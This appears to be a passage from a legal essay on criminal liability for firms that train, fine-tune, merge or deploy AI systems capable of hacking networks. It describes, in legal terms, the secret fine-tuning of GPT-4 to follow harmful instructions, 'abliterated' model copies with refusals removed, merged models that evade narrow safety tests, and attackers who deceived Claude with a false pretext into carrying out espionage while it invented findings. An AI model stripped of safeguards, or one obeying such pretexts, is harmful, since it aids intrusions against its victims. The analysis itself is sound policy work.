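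English law reaches a similar result for A. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the Supreme Court considered a man who had encouraged a friend during a confrontation in which the friend stabbed someone to death. For about three decades, courts had held that a person was guilty if they foresaw that their companion might kill. The Supreme Court ruled that this was wrong, because an accessory needs intention and foresight is only evidence of it. The accessory must also know any existing facts that make the other person's act criminal.

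However, an accessory need not want the crime to happen. The Court gave the example of someone who supplies a weapon to a person with no lawful use for it, intending to help that person commit a crime but not caring which. A general-purpose model has many lawful uses, so a jury could not easily infer that intention from its release. A jury could infer it more easily if the trainer gave a specialised intrusion model to a criminal gang.

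### Ordinary goods and bad customers

Two recent American cases concern businesses that knew some customers were misusing what they supplied. Both were civil claims, so they do not directly settle how a criminal court would treat A.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They argued that the companies knew the group used their platforms and did too little to remove it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the platforms had treated the group like other users and had no meaningful connection with the attack. Just Security cites the decision as support for its distinction between FedEx and Backpage.

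The Court did leave room for cases involving unusually dangerous goods. It referred to *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), in which a drug company posted morphine to a doctor in quantities far beyond normal medical need. The company was guilty of conspiracy because it knew what the doctor was doing and encouraged the large orders. A prosecutor might compare a highly capable hacking model to the morphine. But the drug company had a continuing relationship with one suspicious buyer, and A had no such relationship with B.

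*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) is closer to the criminal rules. Mexico sued American gun makers, alleging that they kept supplying dealers who sold weapons to traffickers. A federal statute protects the makers from most such claims, so Mexico had to show that they had aided violations of gun laws. The Supreme Court applied the ordinary criminal test for aiding and unanimously found Mexico's allegations inadequate. Mexico did not identify particular illegal sales that the makers had helped with, and failing to police independent dealers was not the same as joining in their crimes. Designs that appealed to cartels did not establish aiding either, because they also appealed to lawful buyers.

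A could use most of that reasoning in its defence, because it supplied everyone on the same terms, did not help with B's training, and had no role in C's scaffold. The defence would be weaker if A's staff had helped C debug an intrusion scaffold or had advertised the weights on a criminal forum.

The US Justice Department has also signalled restraint. In August 2025 a senior official, Matthew Galeotti, told the digital-asset industry that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He added that contributing to an open-source project does not create criminal liability without a specific intent to assist a crime. Just Security extends those remarks to AI. The remarks describe enforcement policy, which a later administration could change, and they would not override a statute that made recklessness enough for criminal liability.

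### Help given before any crime

In Britain, a helper can be guilty even if the person being helped never commits the crime. The Serious Crime Act 2007 created three offences, each of which requires an act capable of encouraging or assisting a crime:

| Section | What the helper must have in mind |
|---|---|
| 44 | An intention to encourage or assist the crime |
| 45 | A belief that the crime will be committed and that the act will encourage or assist it |
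| 46 | A belief that one or more of several crimes will be committed, without necessarily knowing which, and that the act will encourage or assist at least one |

Section 44 requires more than foreseeing that the act may help. Sections 45 and 46 do not require a wish to help, but believing that someone *might* commit the crime is not enough. Prosecutors must also address the other elements of the expected crime. If one element is that a system has a certain capability, the helper need only have been reckless about whether the system would have it.

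These offences are a greater threat to A than the rules on accessories, because a publisher can be almost certain that somebody will misuse a model without suspecting anyone in particular. Suppose 10,000 people download the weights, and each independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of training the model to take over networks. The chance that at least one will do so is:

1 − 0.999^10,000 = 99.995%

If A's managers had done that calculation and believed the answer, a prosecutor could argue that they believed the crime *would* happen. The Act makes this easier to argue because it also counts a belief that the crime will happen if certain conditions are met, such as someone funding it.

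A kitchen-knife manufacturer could make a similar calculation, but few people would think it should go to prison. Section 50 therefore gives a defence to a defendant that acted reasonably in the circumstances it knew of, or reasonably believed to exist. The court considers how serious the expected crime was and the defendant's purpose in acting. A could point to the model's lawful uses and to its tests before release. But A would have to prove the defence, which would be harder if it had skipped the tests.

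In *R v Sadique* (2013), the Court of Appeal upheld the section 46 conviction of a man who supplied chemicals that drug dealers used to dilute their product. The chemicals have lawful uses, but the prosecution's case was that his business served the drug trade. A jury would be much less likely to convict a firm whose model was downloaded mostly for ordinary programming.

American federal law has no equivalent general offence. In New York, a person commits the crime of facilitation if they believe they are probably helping someone who intends to commit a crime, and they in fact help that person commit a felony. That wording fits a supplier dealing with a suspicious customer better than a publisher with thousands of unknown downloaders.

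### What the trainer can see and stop

The way A releases its model affects both its knowledge and its opportunities to prevent a crime.

| A's choice | What A can see | What A can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | Download counts and whatever users make public | Its own future releases |
| Sell fine-tuning on its own servers | The customer's account, training data and use of the result | A training run or the customer's access |
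| Keep the model private | Its own staff's work | All authorised use |

A publisher's guilt depends mainly on what it knew and did before release. If B's project becomes public a month later, A can take down its download page, but B already has the weights and needs nothing more from A. Continuing to offer them might count as a new act of assistance to the next downloader, but not to B.

If A sells fine-tuning access instead, B supplies the examples, but A's computers carry out the training and store the new weights. A prosecutor could argue that A and B developed the modified model together and that A possesses it. Williams and colleagues report that many developers say they monitor customers' activity and that some limit the rate of fine-tuning. A developer can also check customers' identities. Each measure helps prevent crime but also gives A information that may later prove what A knew.

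Monitoring will not catch everything. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to secretly train GPT-4 to follow harmful instructions. If B deceived A that way, A might be the innocent agent and B the principal.

If A sells ordinary access without fine-tuning, C can build the scaffold on its own computers, but every request to the model passes through A's servers. A could receive thousands of messages about breaking into one network. According to Just Security, a developer might be criminally liable if it received repeated, credible warnings of specific and serious harm and chose not to use feasible safeguards. It compares this to *People v. Knoller* (2007), a California murder case in which two dogs killed a neighbour after about 30 earlier incidents. An isolated complaint about a general-purpose model would be far weaker evidence.

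English law sometimes punishes a supplier for doing nothing after the danger becomes clear. In *R v Evans* (2009), Evans obtained heroin for her half-sister, who injected it and showed signs of an overdose. Evans stayed with her but did not call for help. Under *Kennedy*, Evans was not guilty for the injection itself, but the Court of Appeal upheld her manslaughter conviction because she had helped to create the danger and then failed to take reasonable steps to save her half-sister. That duty arose in a homicide case, and a court might not extend it to an offence of making AI. If it did, a firm hosting the model could reasonably be expected to cut off access, but a firm that had published the weights might be unable to do anything useful.

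If A keeps the model private, strangers' choices are not an issue, because A's own employees would do any fine-tuning and scaffolding. A could then be the original trainer, the modifier and the deployer at once. If a thief copied the weights, the thief's later work would normally be an intervening act, though a statute could separately punish A for inadequate security.

These rules give firms an incentive to give up control of their models. A firm that keeps control is easier to convict because it is more likely to learn about a crime while it can still stop it. Prosecutors have less evidence against a firm that publishes its weights and stops monitoring their use, even though publication is harder to reverse. A law can reduce that advantage by having courts examine how carefully the firm assessed the risks before release.

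### Weights that become dangerous years later

People can build better systems around A's model without changing its weights. In the invented test used earlier, A's unmodified model succeeded in 15% of trials in C's scaffold. Suppose that three years later, a free scaffold raises that to 55%, above the legal limit of 50%. Anyone who still has the weights can then assemble a prohibited system, although A has done nothing new.

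If the offence is developing the system, the rule that conduct and state of mind must coincide protects A, because A finished that work three years earlier. If A had foreseen the improvement when it released the model, its conduct and state of mind would have coincided, and the remaining dispute would be whether the statute covers a capability that did not yet exist.

When an act is continuing, a guilty mind formed partway through can be enough for an offence. In *Fagan v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1968), a driver stopped his car on a police officer's foot, perhaps by accident, and then refused to move it. The court treated leaving the car there as part of one continuing act, so his later intention was enough for assault. Running a model on A's servers is a similar continuing act, but a training run or an upload is not. Keeping the download page open might also count as a continuing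 act.

The ban on retroactive crimes gives A less protection than it may seem to. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights and the US Constitution both prevent a legislature from punishing conduct that was lawful when it took place. If A trained its model in 2026 and the offence took effect in 2028, A could not be guilty of developing the model. But if the offence already existed in 2026, the ban does not protect A, because the only thing that has changed since then is the performance of other people's scaffolds.

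A could still argue that it had no fair warning, because nobody could have known in 2026 what scaffolds would achieve in 2029. European human rights law requires a criminal statute to be clear enough for people to foresee the consequences of their actions, with legal advice if necessary. American courts apply a similar principle when a judge gives an old statute an unexpected new meaning. They would have good reason to read "develop" as referring to what the system could do at the time, unless the legislature had clearly said otherwise.

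Possession is different because it continues. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), the US Supreme Court allowed Georgia to ban the possession of alcohol that the owner had bought lawfully before the ban, because the state was punishing him for keeping it afterwards. A legislature could therefore require A to delete old weights after they became dangerous, if it gave A notice and time to comply.

### Whether A should bear the risk

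The practical reason to hold A responsible is that some precautions are possible only before release. A chooses the pretraining data, can test how the model responds to fine-tuning and scaffolding, and decides whether to publish the weights. B can add safeguards to its own version but cannot withdraw the original from everyone else. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators require original trainers to consider likely modifications when they assess risk. Trainers could leave a safety margin, so that a modest improvement after release does not give the model dangerous capabilities. They could also have a duty to identify the modifications most likely to create unacceptable risks and to add safeguards where feasible.

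However, Williams and colleagues propose regulation rather than imprisonment, and they warn that even regulating original trainers may lead those firms to prohibit useful modifications, keep long records of customers' conversations and gain power over smaller competitors. Many of the proposed precautions are impractical once the weights are public. A criminal penalty would strengthen those effects, because a manager facing prison has more reason to refuse an open release than one facing a fine.

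Punishing A for B's choices is also unfair if A took sensible precautions, because B's engineers could have stopped at any time and A had no power to make them. Panattoni relates this kind of problem to the "dilemma of control", the difficulty of predicting a technology's social effects early enough to control them. That difficulty is a good reason to continue supervision, but not to assume that a harmful outcome proves an earlier crime.

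These objections are much weaker if A is charged with its own failure to take precautions. If A published its weights without testing them, or ignored a test in which cheap fine-tuning produced the prohibited capability, a court could judge that decision on what A knew at the time, without holding A responsible for everything strangers did later. But even this narrower offence could deter universities and small firms from releasing weights openly. In its worst-case test of gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget, and few small developers could afford to test against one.

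## When the modifier is liable

Firm B is easier to blame than Firm A, because B chose the training tasks and knew what it was training for. But B did not build its model from scratch, and in the earlier hypothetical test, its version took over the network in only 20% of trials before Firm C added a scaffold. A prosecutor who charges B must first show that changing an existing model can count as making a prohibited system.

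### Three tests for when a change counts as making

A legislature could look at how much compute the modifier used, as the EU does with its one-third rule. Hacker and Holweg accept that a compute threshold is clear and predictable, but point out that even minimal fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour significantly and unexpectedly. Williams and colleagues add that modifiers may be unable to measure their own compute accurately, and suggest counting the fine-tuning data instead. Data is easier to count, but the s1 project raised a model's scores sharply with only 1,000 examples.

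Another test, used for "material improvement" in ControlAI's draft, compares the model's capability before and after the change. This is closer to the law's purpose, but the size of the improvement doesn't determine whether the modified model is dangerous, because that also depends on how capable the model was before the change.

A fixed line avoids that problem because the court has to decide only whether the modified model has the prohibited capability. The Future of Life Institute's *Product Liability Model Bill* (2026), a draft civil statute for American states, bases its test on what a model can do, "whether through initial design or subsequent fine-tuning".

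The three tests can give different results for the same modifier. The table assumes a compute line of one-third, a capability test that requires a gain of at least 20 points, and a fixed line at a score of 50.

| Modifier's work | Share of original compute | Score before and after | One-third of compute | Gain of 20 points | Line at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches the model a new language | 40% | 2 → 3 | Maker | No | No |
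| Gives a weak model security training | 0.4% | 5 → 45 | No | Maker | No |
| Slightly improves a strong model | 0.4% | 45 → 52 | No | No | Maker |
| Firm B, tested in C's scaffold | 0.4% | 15 → 70 | No | Maker | Maker |

For a serious crime, the fixed line is the best of the three, because it convicts nobody whose model remains below the prohibited level. But it needs refinement, because a modifier who reduces a model's score from 70 to 55 has produced a new model above the line while making it safer. Other modifiers change the weights without adding any ability. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 18 direct descendants there, 13 of them quantised copies, which store the weights less precisely to save memory.

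A sensible rule would therefore treat modifiers as makers only if their own change took the model from below the threshold to above it. Anyone else who handles a prohibited model could still be guilty of possessing or supplying it. The statute would also have to specify the scaffold used in the test, because B's version scores 20 without a scaffold and 70 with C's.

### The offence of adapting an image generator

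The nearest enacted crime aimed at AI tools is the British offence concerning generators of child sexual abuse images. Section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 creates it for England and Wales by adding section 46A to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, and the next two sections create equivalents for Northern Ireland and Scotland. A person commits the offence by:

- making or adapting a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of," such images; or
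- possessing, supplying or offering to supply a thing that someone has made or adapted for that use.

A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The offence also covers acts abroad by British nationals and companies. If a company commits the offence, any officer who consented to it or connived at it is also guilty.

Someone who fine-tunes an ordinary image model to produce illegal images has adapted it, even though they did not train it from scratch. The prosecution need not prove that they used a minimum amount of compute or created a new model. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes the crime as adapting a "CSA image generator". Read literally, that would cover only changes to a tool that already made such images. A March 2026 amendment avoided this problem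 by referring to adapting "a thing" for making them. The minister, Lord Hanson, called the government's changes minor and said they were meant to clarify the offences (Hansard, 2026).

The word "facilitating" also covers a modifier who publishes only a low-rank adapter. The adapter facilitates the creation of the images, so its maker cannot avoid liability by leaving somebody else to combine it with the original weights. The original trainer normally commits no offence, because it did not make its model for that use.

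The available defences depend on what the defendant did, and the defendant has to prove them.

| Defence | Possessing | Supplying or offering | Making or adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the generator unasked and did not keep it too long | Yes | No | No |
| Did not know, or have cause to suspect, what it was | Yes | Yes | No |
| Acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime | Yes | Yes | Yes |
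| Acted for the security services or the regulator Ofcom | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A modifier cannot use the defence of ignorance, presumably because Parliament assumed that people who adapt something for a use know what that use is. Section 46A doesn't expressly require intention, but a court would probably find that requirement in the words "for use", especially since courts normally presume that serious crimes need a guilty mind.

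Parliament took a different approach to generators of fake intimate images in section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Someone counts as adapting a thing for that use if a reasonable person would think so, whatever the adapter intended. The defendant has a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent its use without the consent of the person shown. The maximum sentence is three years.

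The section 99 offence has been in force since 29 June 2026. The offence on child abuse images became law on 29 April, but in late August the official text of Part 5 of the Act still listed it without a start date.

These offences depend on a tool's intended use, which is harder to judge for hacking skill because companies pay for it to test their own defences. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 already makes it a crime to make or adapt a program or data intending someone to use it for a hacking offence, with a maximum of two years in prison. B would be guilty under that section if it trained its model for criminal hackers, but not if it trained the same model for defenders. An offence defined by capability would treat the two models alike, which is its main attraction for people worried about theft or accidents but its main drawback for legitimate security firms.

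### Fine-tuning as "capability reconfiguration"

Civil lawyers have also been working out what a modifier should be liable for. Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, objects that existing liability rules treat fine-tuning by outsiders as an ordinary use of a model. Zhang argues that fine-tuning changes what the model does, its risks and the settings it suits, and calls this "capability reconfiguration". Zhang proposes a form of liability with five elements, which might apply to B as follows.

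| Zhang's element | In a civil claim against B | In a criminal case |
|---|---|---|
| Control over capability as the basis for responsibility | B answers for changes within its control | Carries over well, because the training was B's own act |
| A duty of care throughout fine-tuning | B must take care before, during and after training | Needs a specific statutory duty, since ordinary carelessness is rarely a crime |
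| A separate regime for data liability | B answers for its choice of training data | Could become an offence of training on specified material |
| Objective foreseeability of expanded capability | B answers for what a reasonable developer would have foreseen | Carries over badly to a crime with a long sentence |
| Risk disclosure and record-keeping | B must warn others and keep records | Could become a minor offence of its own |

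*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) finds the same emphasis on control in European law, which can treat someone who substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer. The paper argues that the duty to assess a system's capabilities cannot rest only with the firm that supplied the model.

Objective foreseeability is much harder to transfer from civil to criminal law. A civil court can fairly order a careless firm to compensate its victims even if nobody at the firm saw the danger. Imprisoning people at the firm requires a stronger justification, which is why *R v G* held that defendants are reckless only if they were aware of the risk. ControlAI's draft shows that a legislature can choose an objective standard for a crime, but it does not establish that this choice is justified.

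Civil claims also usually require harm. Under the revised European product liability rules described by Hacker and Holweg, a modifier is liable for death, injury, or damage to consumers' property or data. B could keep a model capable of taking over networks on a server for years without anyone having a claim. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in the Yale Journal on Regulation that liability after the event is not enough on its own for the most advanced AI, and calls for supervision beforehand. This argument supports regulation at least as much as prosecution.

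Zhang's label also depends on a disputed factual assumption. Fine-tuning sometimes creates an ability and sometimes only makes an existing one reliable, so a criminal court could not presume that B had reconfigured anything important, and the prosecution would have to prove what B added.

### A lawful aim and a dangerous result

Zhang lists "capability spillover" among the typical risks of fine-tuning. For example, if B trains its model to find and repair flaws in software, the model is quite likely to become good at exploiting them too, because repairing a flaw and exploiting it both require finding it first.

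B did not adapt the model for breaking into networks, so an offence modelled on section 46A would not cover B. Under wording like that of section 99, the court would ask how a reasonable person would describe B's work, which might depend on the training tasks. Repairing faulty programs looks innocent, but if half of the tasks rewarded the model for gaining control of a machine, B would struggle to argue that it was only building a repair tool.

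Once B learns what the model can do, publishing it could be a knowing crime, and so could keeping it if the law forbids possession, though the training B has already finished does not become one. B therefore needs a lawful way to delete the model or report it without confessing to a crime. Otherwise firms like B would have a reason to stop testing.

### Ten small changes

Suppose instead that ten strangers modify A's model in turn. The model's score starts at 2, and each stranger uses 0.4% of A's compute and adds 5 points. The score is 47 after nine changes and 52 after the tenth.

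None of the ten modifiers comes near the one-third compute line, and none raises the model's score by 20 points. Adding their compute together would not help, since the total is only 4% of A's. The legislature could instead measure each version against A's original model, but then the fourth modifier would reach the 20-point limit with a model that scores only 22. Only the tenth modifier crosses the fixed line.

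A person who knowingly fits the last part to a bomb is guilty of building it, whoever made the other parts. The same reasoning supports convicting the tenth person to modify a model, though this may seem unfair when nine others did the same thing. But it depends on knowledge, and the tenth modifier may not know that the model was already at 47. Laufer and colleagues found that a third of the models on Hugging Face had no model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and risks. Cards also tended to become shorter from one generation to the next, and licences tended to become more permissive, sometimes departing from the original terms.

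The first nine are not accessories unless they meant to help with the crime. If all ten had agreed to divide the work, prosecutors could charge them with conspiracy. Under ControlAI's broader draft, each of the ten could be guilty alone if they were deliberately improving hacking ability and an expert considered 5 points a meaningful increase.

### Two models merged by a third person

A person can also combine two fine-tuned models without training anything. In the simplest form of merging, the software takes a weighted average of the changes that each modifier made to the same original model:

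merged change = (1 − λ) × first change + λ × second change

With λ at 0.5, each contributes equally. For a model with 30 billion weights, the calculation takes about three operations per weight, or 9×10^10 FLOP. That is one 40-billionth of the compute used for B's fine-tuning, and far too little to trigger a compute test.

Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, examined what happens to abilities and tendencies that nobody trained for when models are merged. They used models that had learned bad medical or financial advice and then began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. When both source models had this tendency, the merged model kept 83% to 96% of it. When only one had it, an equal merge with a harmless model left 1% or less.

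They also tested whether merging two models that were weak at a task could produce one that was strong at it. The task was to extract a secret word that another model had been trained to conceal. The source models succeeded at most 9.5% of the time and the merged models at most 12.6%, while a model trained on both sources' tasks together reached 23.7%.

These results suggest that people will rarely create a dangerous ability by accident when they merge harmless models. But Zhou and Rodolà merged only adapters, on models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Engineers also routinely use merging to combine skills they trained deliberately. If one model could find flaws and another could move through a network, a merged model might do both.

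If a merged model has a prohibited ability that neither source model had, the person who merged them should count as its maker. If both source models already had the ability, that person has mainly possessed and copied it. Testing the merged model can also mislead. In one of Zhou and Rodolà's experiments, a merged model kept 37% of its trained harmful behaviour but only 10% of the broader tendency. Someone who tested only for the broader tendency might wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

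### Removing refusals and nothing else

Many modifiers do not try to add any skill. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that hundreds of "abliterated" versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss have appeared, altered to no longer refuse requests.

Merging can have a similar effect. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports mixing two models' finished weights with their earlier, purely pretrained weights. Scores on a test of toxic writing became worse, but scores for hazardous knowledge hardly moved, staying between 60% and 62% for one model. The paper argues that this adds no new risk, because the pretrained weights are already public. That argument fails if the original trainer published only the version that refuses harmful requests.

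Hacker and Holweg would usually treat a change to the weights that disables refusals as a substantial modification, however little compute it takes. Williams and colleagues propose that a modifier who knowingly makes a significant change to a regulated model's safeguards should have to register with the authorities and show that the risk is acceptable.

Those are reasonable regulatory duties, but they do not settle who made a prohibited system. Suppose a model scores 0 as published and 60 without its refusals. The person who removed the refusals is the maker if the statute requires models to be tested as published, but A is the maker if it requires them to be tested with refusals removed. Under the first rule, a hobbyist who disliked unnecessary refusals could face the same sentence as a team that spent months teaching a model to hack. A lesser offence of knowingly disabling a safeguard against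 a prohibited ability would describe the hobbyist's conduct better.

### What the modifier must know

American courts have faced a similar problem with rifles. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), police found an AR-15, normally a semi-automatic weapon, that someone had converted to fire automatically by filing away a metal stop that prevents this and adding parts from a military M-16. Harold Staples said the rifle had never fired automatically while he had it and that he did not know it could. The trial judge told the jury that prosecutors needed to prove only that he knew he had a dangerous device of a type likely to be regulated. The jury convicted him of possessing an unregistered machine gun.

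The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that prosecutors had to prove Staples knew of the features that made his rifle a machine gun under the statute, though not that he knew the law required him to register it. The Court reasoned that many Americans lawfully own guns, so owning one does not warn a person of strict regulation as owning a hand grenade does. It was also reluctant to assume that Congress meant to impose a sentence of up to ten years in prison on people who did not know the relevant facts.

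Applied to AI, the rule would require B to know what its model can do. If the legal limit is success in half of trials, B must know that the model succeeds that often but need not know the limit. Most fine-tuned models are more like ordinary rifles than grenades, since thousands of people modify models for harmless reasons. A model that its maker advertises for breaking into networks is closer to a grenade.

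The decision does not guarantee this result. The Court called its holding narrow and said Congress could remove the requirement with explicit wording. Two years later, Keeney (1996) told federal prosecutors in *Application of Staples v. United States* that appeal courts disagreed about whether the rule covered every weapon regulated by the same Act. The American bill on superintelligence expressly punishes recklessness, so prosecutors might need to prove only that B consciously ignored a serious risk that its model had the banned trait.

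The comparison with rifles is weakest on testing. The Court observed that a gun may not look automatic, but that firing it would immediately show that it is. Running a model a few times may not reveal a dangerous capability. If B's version succeeds in 20% of attempts without a scaffold, there is still an 11% chance that ten attempts will all fail. Even if B measured that rate exactly, B would not know that it rises to 70% in C's scaffold, which B has never seen.

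Proper testing can also cost as much as the modification. A long hacking run with GLM-5.2 cost $46, so 100 trials at that price would cost $4,600, about the same as the computing for B's fine-tuning. B would also need a realistic network and people able to build a good scaffold.

A modifier without those facilities still knows which tasks it trained the model on, why it chose them, and what test results and warnings the original trainer published. Prosecutors can ask a jury to infer knowledge from this evidence, along with internal messages and sales material. A firm that trains a model on thousands of intrusion exercises and cancels its tests to avoid seeing the results risks a finding of willful blindness. A student who fine-tunes a model on poetry does not run that risk, even if the model turns out to be dangerous.

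### Finding the modifiers

Even a well-drafted offence may be hard to enforce because so many organisations can modify models. Williams and colleagues report that the number of organisations using one Microsoft service that lets customers modify models grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. Hacker and Holweg argue that it is generally cheaper for one original trainer to add safeguards than for a thousand downstream firms to add them.

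Modifiers can also hide what they have done. *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) considers a person who fine-tunes an open model on illegal material and offers access to the result while claiming it is the original. An investigator who can only send requests to that service cannot inspect the weights.

Supporters of an offence can reply that few of these modifiers could build a system that takes over networks, because that needs specialist skill and a strong model to start from. The point about needing a strong model was more convincing in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning* (2025) shows that Anthropic and OpenAI kept the weights of their best models private and sold fine-tuning only for older or smaller ones. But according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight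 Models*, the Chinese company Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, after the model had beaten every rival in blind tests of one kind of programming. Anyone with enough hardware can now start from a very capable model.

Adding a difficult ability still takes considerable skill. The modifier needs good training tasks, a reliable way to score them and engineers who can keep a long training run stable. Investigators looking for such projects would have fewer suspects than they might expect from the number of modified models. Removing refusals takes much less skill, as the hundreds of altered copies of gpt-oss show, and police could not realistically pursue everyone who does it.

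The authorities can also act through the sites that host published models. Under section 46A, a host that did not know it was storing an illegal generator commits no offence if it removes the file promptly once it finds out. A similar rule for hacking models would give hosts a strong reason to respond to warnings. It would limit the spread of B's version without anyone having to identify B, but it would not affect copies already downloaded.

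## When the deployer is liable

Firm C is the only one of the three firms that ran the prohibited system, but unlike the other two, it trained nothing. If a statute punishes "training" or "developing" such a system, prosecutors must first show that what C did counts as one or the other.

### Whether running a model can be development

What C did is almost certainly not "training", because C never adjusted the model's weights. An agent that keeps notes on what worked and reads them before its next attempt is a harder case, because it improves with experience, as a model does in training, but only a text file changes. British and American judges tend to resolve real doubt about the meaning of a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, so a court would probably not call this training either.

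"Developing" is more open to interpretation. Ordinarily, people develop a thing before they use it, which suggests that running a system isn't developing it. A taxi firm, for example, doesn't develop a car by driving it further than the maker expected. The argument is stronger when a statute lists several verbs, because courts presume that each one adds something. ControlAI's draft has separate offences for developing a system and for deploying or operating it, and its forfeiture clause lists "development, training, testing, deployment or operation". If running a system were already development, "deployment" and "operation" would be unnecessary.

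The argument from function is based on what C produced. The statute forbids developing a *system*, and no system with the capability existed until C's engineers wrote their code, watched the agents fail and revised it. Most programmers would call that development. The forfeiture clause also covers source code and software tools adapted for developing superintelligence, which suggests that ordinary programming can be part of the crime. By the rule of thumb used earlier, C's hundredfold increase in tokens had about the same effect as multiplying the training compute by 25.

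But taken to its limit, the functional argument would make someone a developer for writing a better prompt, or for letting a subscription agent work overnight instead of for an hour. It helps to apply both arguments to each thing C did.

| What C did | By ordinary meaning | By function |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote and refined the scaffold | Developing a system, though not a model | Developing |
| Raised the token limit from 1 million to 100 million | Using | Developing, if the capability appears only at the higher limit |
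| Chose a task and started the agents | Using | Using |

The arguments lead to different results only for the token limit. Ordinary meaning should prevail there, because few people would expect to become the developer of a banned system by changing a number in a settings file. But a firm that raised the limit on someone else's scaffold would have a prohibited system without having developed one, so it could be liable only under a separate offence of operating the system.

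An operating offence also lets prosecutors rely on what C learns from its logs while the agents are running, even if C has finished its development work by then.

### The people behind one deployment

C wrote its own scaffold, chose the task and paid for the computing. Elsewhere, four different parties may share that work.

| Role | What they do | What they can know | Guilt that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
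| Framework author | Publishes general-purpose agent software | How it performs with the models they tested | Accessory, if they knowingly and intentionally help an offender |
| Assembling firm | Chooses the model, tools, permissions and budget | What the whole system can do, if it tests properly | Principal |
| User | Gives the system a goal | Their own purpose, but rarely what is inside the system | Principal in an ordinary hacking crime, if they wanted a break-in |
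| Cloud host | Rents out the chips | Who the customer is and how much computing they use | Usually none, unless it breaks a reporting duty |

The difficult question for the framework author and the host is when ordinary business becomes criminal help. Just Security draws three factors from the Backpage and FedEx prosecutions: how specific the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and whether the firm shaped its business around them. None of these counts against an author whose software books travel for one person and repairs programs for another. That changes if the author knowingly helps an intruder debug an attack, or adds a feature that only intruders would want.

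The firm that assembles the system is the natural principal because it can see and change every part of it. If it sells the finished agent as a service, it normally operates the system too, while its customers only set goals. A customer who asks for a rival's price list may neither expect nor want the agent to break into the rival's network to get it. A customer who asks for the break-in is guilty of hacking under existing law, whether or not the system is capable enough to be illegal in itself.

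The host knows least, because hosts don't usually read what their customers compute. At the chip speed used earlier, C's 100 billion tokens take about 4,200 chip-hours, which looks like any other small job on a bill. ControlAI's draft would require designated providers of computing to record each customer's identity, the amount supplied and, as far as they know it, the purpose. Any provider, designated or not, would have to tell the government if it knew or suspected that someone was using its computing to commit an offence.

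A provider that broke these duties without a reasonable excuse would face a civil penalty. That suits a business that can report suspicions but can't test its customers' software. The weakness is that a provider will suspect less if it looks less closely. The draft would require the government to publish guidance on warning signs, which is meant to address this.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real operation in which these roles were divided. The company believes the Chinese state sponsored the group behind it, but a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said that China does not support hacking.

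Anthropic supplied the model, Claude, and a general coding agent, Claude Code. The attackers built their own framework around them, using mostly open-source security tools, and gave the model a false account of the work's purpose. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a few.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the move from one main stage to the next. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Claude sometimes exaggerated or invented findings, so the attackers had to check its work.

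Outside experts disputed how much the report proved. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher quoted in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, objected that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that the report contained nothing defenders could use. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, said it was unclear which tasks AI had accelerated and how often people had to step in. Anthropic's Jacob Klein responded to the complaint about evidence by saying that the company had shared technical details privately.

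Klein also told CyberScoop that the operation was not fully automatic. He said that people had built the framework, which was the hardest part, and estimated that the campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about ten.

If the law in the example had applied, the attackers could have argued that their own approvals kept the system outside its ban on systems that can take over well-defended networks "with no person directing the steps". Anthropic's percentages don't settle the point, because they measure shares of the work, whereas the legal question is whether the system could have succeeded without the human share. The reviewers' part was a formality if they nearly always agreed, but the system might have failed without them if they regularly caught invented results. An expert could test this by running the framework with automatic approval, but would first have to obtain it, and Anthropic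 could see only how the attackers used Claude.

If the system did qualify, the attackers would be the principals, because they both assembled and operated it. Anthropic trained the model, wrote the coding agent and sold the inference, but the attackers deceived it, and it is not known to have given them any special help. It was most exposed to liability during the ten days it spent investigating, because a supplier that watches known criminals at work knows what they are doing and can stop them. Anthropic reports that it banned the accounts as it identified them and notified the authorities.

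The attackers' intrusions were already crimes, so an offence defined by a system's capabilities would have added most to existing law before the first intrusion, when the framework existed but had no victims. It would not have made the group easier to arrest. When the people who ran a system are agents of a foreign state, a court may be able to reach only the supplier, and prosecutors may be tempted to stretch the rules to cover it.

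### When one firm trains the model and runs the agents

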